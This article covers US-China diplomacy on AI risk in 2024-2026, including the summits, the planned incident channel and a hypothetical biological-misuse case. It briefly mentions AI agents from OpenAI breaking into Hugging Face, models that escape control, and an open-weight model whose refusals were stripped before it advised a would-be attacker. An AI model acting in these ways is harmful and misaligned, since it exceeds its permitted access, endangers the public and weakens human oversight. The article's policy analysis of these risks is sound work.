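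## What have China and the United States agreed about AI risk?

China and the United States have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risk and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both governments announced these steps after a summit in Washington in September 2026. Neither has published a definition of an incident or announced any agreement on AI and biological weapons. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that November, American officials described two further understandings, one on "joint guardrails" and one on military decisions. China is not known to have confirmed either of them.

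### From Geneva to Beijing

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them. No second round followed. In Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced models and China's misuse of AI, and they had said beforehand that their export controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to protest against American restrictions. Americans involved later complained that diplomats who specialised in relations with the United States had led the Chinese delegation, and that it had included too few people who could discuss the technology. The Chinese complained that Washington was asking for help with the risks of a technology it was trying to keep from them.

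In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' written accounts record this. The understanding required little of either country, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine and neither can check that the other is complying. But it is clear what the two leaders endorsed, which is not true of some later announcements.

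Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025), Xi proposed that the two countries work together on several subjects, including AI and infectious diseases. He listed AI and infectious diseases separately, and it was unclear how the White House responded.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 for the first of three meetings with Xi that year. Chinese officials now describe the aim of these meetings as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They treat dialogue on AI as part of that relationship, but the specific measures that both governments cite date from September.

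### The Washington summit

The AI dialogue began during trade talks shortly before the September summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, and China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

That arrangement corrects one fault of the Geneva talks, because He and Bessent have far more authority than the diplomats who met there. It also ties the discussion of AI risk to arguments about tariffs and minerals. If the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue has no separate forum in which to continue.

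The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent told CNBC he wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, such as rogue AI agents and non-state actors. Keeping capable models away from non-state actors is the American aim most relevant to biology, because both governments say they fear terrorists and criminals. That aim is also hard to reconcile with releasing models openly, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

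The two governments' accounts of the summit largely matched. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet again in November. China's Foreign Ministry said the dialogue would cover AI's "risks and benefits". China also said that the two armed forces would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, which might help if an AI system set off a military alarm.

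The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", and called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". Beijing reportedly said it valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that stopped short of adopting it.

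Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. A text about "SI incidents" could therefore be read as covering every chatbot on the market or no existing system. The researchers' definition might also exclude a protein design model that can't hold a conversation, even though such a model could be useful to someone planning harm.

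The leaders also gave different reasons for talking. Xi said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to develop the technology "for good" and keep it "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was at least a year ahead. That position is compatible with sharing warnings, but perhaps not with sharing the details of a model's dangerous abilities.

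Two days after the summit, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Because China prefers the UN, it has reason to keep its dialogue with Washington modest, or at least to describe it that way.

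### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said something similar at the Shanghai conference in July.

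The American account came largely from what Trump and Bessent said after they got home. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he didn't say what the guardrails would restrict, who would write them or when they would apply.

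The announcement surprised people because Trump had spent the week arguing against regulation. In Shenzhen he warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may see no contradiction, since he objects to "globalist" rules and two presidents can make a deal without an international body. The guardrails are so far an unwritten intention that only one of the two leaders has described.

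Bessent gave more detail about military AI, but he described two different commitments in a single interview. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first commitment, but the second might allow it if a general had ordered the battle.

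No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, both governments put the Lima understanding of 2024 in writing. It is still plausible that Xi said something like what Bessent described, because China has called for human control of weapons since 2021. In the VOA article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

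The table sets out who has publicly stated each point.

| Point | China's account | The American account | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Channel for AI incidents (Washington, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Dialogue to meet again in November (Washington) | Yes, as the "AI Dialogue" | Yes, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Both |
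| Leaders adopt the term "super intelligence" (Washington) | Keeps "AI" | Yes | United States only |
| More coordination on AI safety risks (Shenzhen) | Yes, in Xi's words | Compatible with Trump's and Bessent's remarks | Mainly China |
| "Joint guardrails" (Shenzhen) | No known confirmation | Yes, from Trump | United States only |
| Humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen) | General call for human control | Yes, from Bessent | United States only |

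### The November round

It is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism, in meetings and online. On 24 November, a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the session as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of it since.

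Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the September session, so they would be the obvious people to lead the next one. They spoke by video on 6 November, together with the US Trade Representative. The Chinese summary of the call, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covered trade and China's "serious concern" over new American restrictions but didn't mention AI.

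No official agenda is public either, and neither government has said that biological misuse was on it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, gives AI help with bioweapons as an example of a risk that worries both countries. The AI-generated summary above the article overstates this by saying that the talks "focus on" bioweapons, among other subjects.

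Bessent came closest to describing an agenda in a speech in November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges could easily include biology, because American companies and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory already test models for dangerous biological knowledge and could compare their methods without sharing their results.

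Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, discussed the agenda for the November AI talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person connected to the Chinese negotiators, who said the specific questions were left to November because time was short in September. The account suggested three subjects: how to classify and grade AI risks, how to report incidents, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Its examples of incidents were models that escape control, and it didn't mention biology.

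The next opportunity for the leaders themselves is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they have agreed to meet.

### What an incident channel needs

The two countries have announced a channel but have not said who will answer it. They also have not said publicly what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

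| Need | What is public | Difficulty for a biological case |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | None | The model may have worked exactly as designed |
| Domestic reporting duties | Partial, in both countries | The people who notice first may not be AI companies |
| A threshold for calling | "Serious" or "major" incidents | Waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting for an outbreak |
| A named contact on each side | None; Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Health and police officials hold the evidence |

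The definition of an incident matters most because it determines which events anyone looks for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asked whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Most of the public discussion has been about AI agents that attack computers, after agents from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, said a hotline suits this case because if AI agents from one country entered sensitive systems in the other, the second government would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. A call explaining that a company had made a mistake and was shutting the agents down could prevent a dangerous reaction.

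Governments can only share information about incidents they know of. China's duty to report cybersecurity incidents would probably not cover someone misusing a legally downloaded model. In the United States, California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the law mostly covers harm that has already occurred, and reports to a state office may not reach the Treasury. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China before the federal government did. California might at least provide an example of a useful incident report.

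In remarks that the Hong Kong Economic Journal published in Chinese, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, rather than "a bunch of agents", for the Hugging Face attack. If American officials hold companies responsible for such incidents, companies will have a reason to prevent them, but may also have a reason to consult lawyers before telling the government about them.

The threshold for reporting has to avoid both too many warnings and warnings that come too late. If 15 developers each reported 20 worrying conversations about biology a week, officials would receive 300, most of them from students, vaccine researchers and novelists. If developers reported only cases of proven harm, officials might receive no reports for years and then get one after people had fallen ill. A sensible threshold would lie between these, perhaps at credible evidence that a person intended harm and had received help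 that was hard to find elsewhere. Officials would need biologists to judge how hard that help was to find.

A vice premier and a treasury secretary are well suited to leading such a channel, but not to answering urgent calls at any hour. Each side needs an office that is always open and can reach a biologist, a police officer and someone at the AI company within hours. The United States divides this work among the Treasury, the Commerce Department's AI testers, the FBI and the health agencies, much as China separates AI from biosecurity.

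### A biological case

Suppose an American company that makes DNA refuses an order that worries its staff and reports it to the FBI. Investigators find that the customer doesn't work in a laboratory and had been taking advice from a Chinese open-weight model. Someone had removed the model's refusals and posted the altered copy online. Nobody is ill, and it isn't clear how much the advice would have helped.

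1. The FBI has to decide whether to tell the officials who run the channel. It may be reluctant, because it is preparing a prosecution and doesn't want details to leak.
2. Those officials have to decide whether this is an AI incident. If an incident means a model that escapes control, it isn't one, because the model obeyed its user. If the definition includes serious misuse, it qualifies.
3. They have to decide whether it is serious enough. No one has been hurt, so a threshold based on harm would rule out a call. A threshold based on credible danger might not.
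4. They call the Chinese contact and name the model and the altered copy. They leave out the customer's questions and the model's answers, because a written record of these would be dangerous in itself.
5. The Chinese contact has to find an office that can act. The Cyberspace Administration knows the developer, the health and science ministries know biology, and the Ministry of State Security investigates deliberate attacks.
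6. China replies with what it has done, or at least confirms that it has received the warning.

The call could still help, though it can't undo the release. The developer could check its next version for the same weakness before publishing it. The most valuable step, which doesn't involve the AI model, would probably be for Chinese companies that make DNA to look for similar requests from the same customer or his associates.

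The Chinese side would also wonder about the motive for a warning. Bessent has said that America's technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and some American officials would like other countries to stop using them. If the press reported a warning the next day as an argument for banning Chinese AI, Beijing would treat later warnings as propaganda. Both governments would therefore need to promise to keep warnings private for some time.

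If the model is American and the suspect is in China, the company could read the conversations on its own servers and suspend the account. But it might not know whether the user was a criminal, a student or a government scientist doing legitimate research under a false location. If American officials suspected a state laboratory, they would probably keep quiet, since calling Beijing would reveal what they could see. The channel is best suited to cases where neither government is a suspect.

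Once people fall ill, international health rules require China to notify the World Health Organization of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The United States left that organisation in January 2026, so a direct line between Beijing and Washington is now more useful. But the health rules concern the disease, and officials investigating an outbreak may not know for weeks whether AI was involved.

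### The case for agreeing on terms

A scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that China and the United States develop shared terms for AI risk. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argued that the two sides could not coordinate on anything further until they agreed on which situations count as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.

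TC260 has applied the phrase "loss of control" to knowledge of biological weapons, which could cause misunderstanding. If China warned the United States about "loss of control" in a biological laboratory, an American official might prepare for a rogue AI agent when the Chinese were worried about a leaked file.

The proposal is modest, which is mostly an advantage, because a glossary doesn't require either side to reveal how good its models are. But the two governments could spend years on definitions, which diplomats can discuss without risk, while the channel goes unused. They could avoid some of this delay by starting with examples. If officials went through ten hypothetical cases and said which ones they would call the other side about, they would soon find where they disagreed, and could then work out the general wording.

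### Perceptions and shared interests

The usual argument for cooperation on biology is that an epidemic would harm both countries, whoever started it. If a terrorist obtained a pathogen, both governments would have an interest in knowing how. The two countries could also contribute different things, since the United States has companies with long experience of testing models for biological risk, and China has many of the most popular open models and a large DNA industry.

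In *Trump-Xi Summit*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published on the day the Washington talks opened, NTI's Nathan Paxton points out that biological tools reveal almost nothing about a user's intentions, so governments have to guess at each other's. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

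Paxton argues, roughly, that American statements about AI could lead to an arms race that neither side wants. Prominent Americans say that the United States must keep its lead in AI and shut China out, and some of them also say that the technology might end humanity. A Chinese leader who takes both statements seriously may conclude that the United States is acquiring something extremely dangerous and refusing to share it, whatever assurances it gives. The leader might then reconsider whether the Americans also want biological weapons. If China responded by expanding its own biological defences, Americans could see this as preparation for an attack.

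Paxton warns that this could happen but doesn't claim that China has already changed its view. There are reasons to doubt that China would go so far. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, as Paxton acknowledges, which makes them less attractive to a state than to a group with nothing to lose. China's leaders can also see that American companies are mostly competing for customers. But the two countries already distrust each other in this field, as their accusations over the biological weapons treaty show.

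If the danger comes partly from what each side believes about the other's abilities, exaggeration does harm. When an American company advertises how much its model knows about viruses, or a Chinese laboratory stays silent about its tests, the other side has to guess at the actual abilities. Publishing test results in a common format would help a little, even if the results were unflattering.

Paxton also describes recent cases that show how difficult the judgement is. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic reported misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported one user who had tried to write a guide to making one. Anthropic judged intent partly by users' countries, institutions and efforts to hide their location. In one case its safeguards let a user receive information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. A Chinese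 official could reasonably ask whether identical requests from Beijing and Boston would have received the same treatment.

Critics of cooperation argue that experts can't compare biological tests properly without discussing what makes an answer dangerous, and that this discussion could help a weapons programme. Officials can reduce this risk by comparing scores and methods instead of questions and answers, but they can't remove it, because a rival can use even a score to decide which model to steal.

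China and the United States both supported the Tianjin Guidelines in 2021, so they have some experience to build on. They could also discuss Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty, if he supplies the details. In September 2026, however, the Chinese Foreign Ministry avoided a direct question about AI and biological weapons. If diplomats won't discuss the subject in public, a closed session on testing may be the best place to begin.

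### Chips and calls to slow down

The dispute over chips is the strongest reason for doubt. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Until then, Chinese companies could use data centres abroad to rent computing power they weren't allowed to build at home. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

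According to Mint, Bessent's Treasury directed and wrote the rule together with the National Security Council. Bessent therefore wants China to trust him with warnings about its models while he helps decide how much computing power it can have. He sees no conflict, and told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, took the opposite view a week earlier. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that he called for more dialogue on AI and opposed turning too many questions into matters of security.

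Disputes over chips derailed the Geneva talks but have not yet derailed the current ones. Both leaders seem to want calm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him more willing to approve discussions, though Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. If Chinese models caught up, an American president could lose that confidence and might become less willing to compare tests just as the comparison became more useful.

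Beijing is also suspicious of Americans who want to slow AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced models. Guo's complaint about "threat narratives" and the attack on Amodei in *Global Times* came the same month. Chinese official texts describe many of the same risks, but the Chinese objection is that some of the people who warn about them also want to keep China behind. Paxton, who is no defender of Beijing, counts Amodei's essay among the calls to preserve America's advantage and deny China the gains.

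Chinese officials therefore have a reason to interpret calls to slow AI development as calls for China to stay behind. A pause would keep American companies ahead, while export controls continued to hold back Chinese ones. This objection is strong as long as Washington proposes restraint while keeping its chip controls. It is much weaker against biological safeguards that apply equally to both countries, such as testing models before release or screening DNA orders, because neither would stop a Chinese company from catching up.
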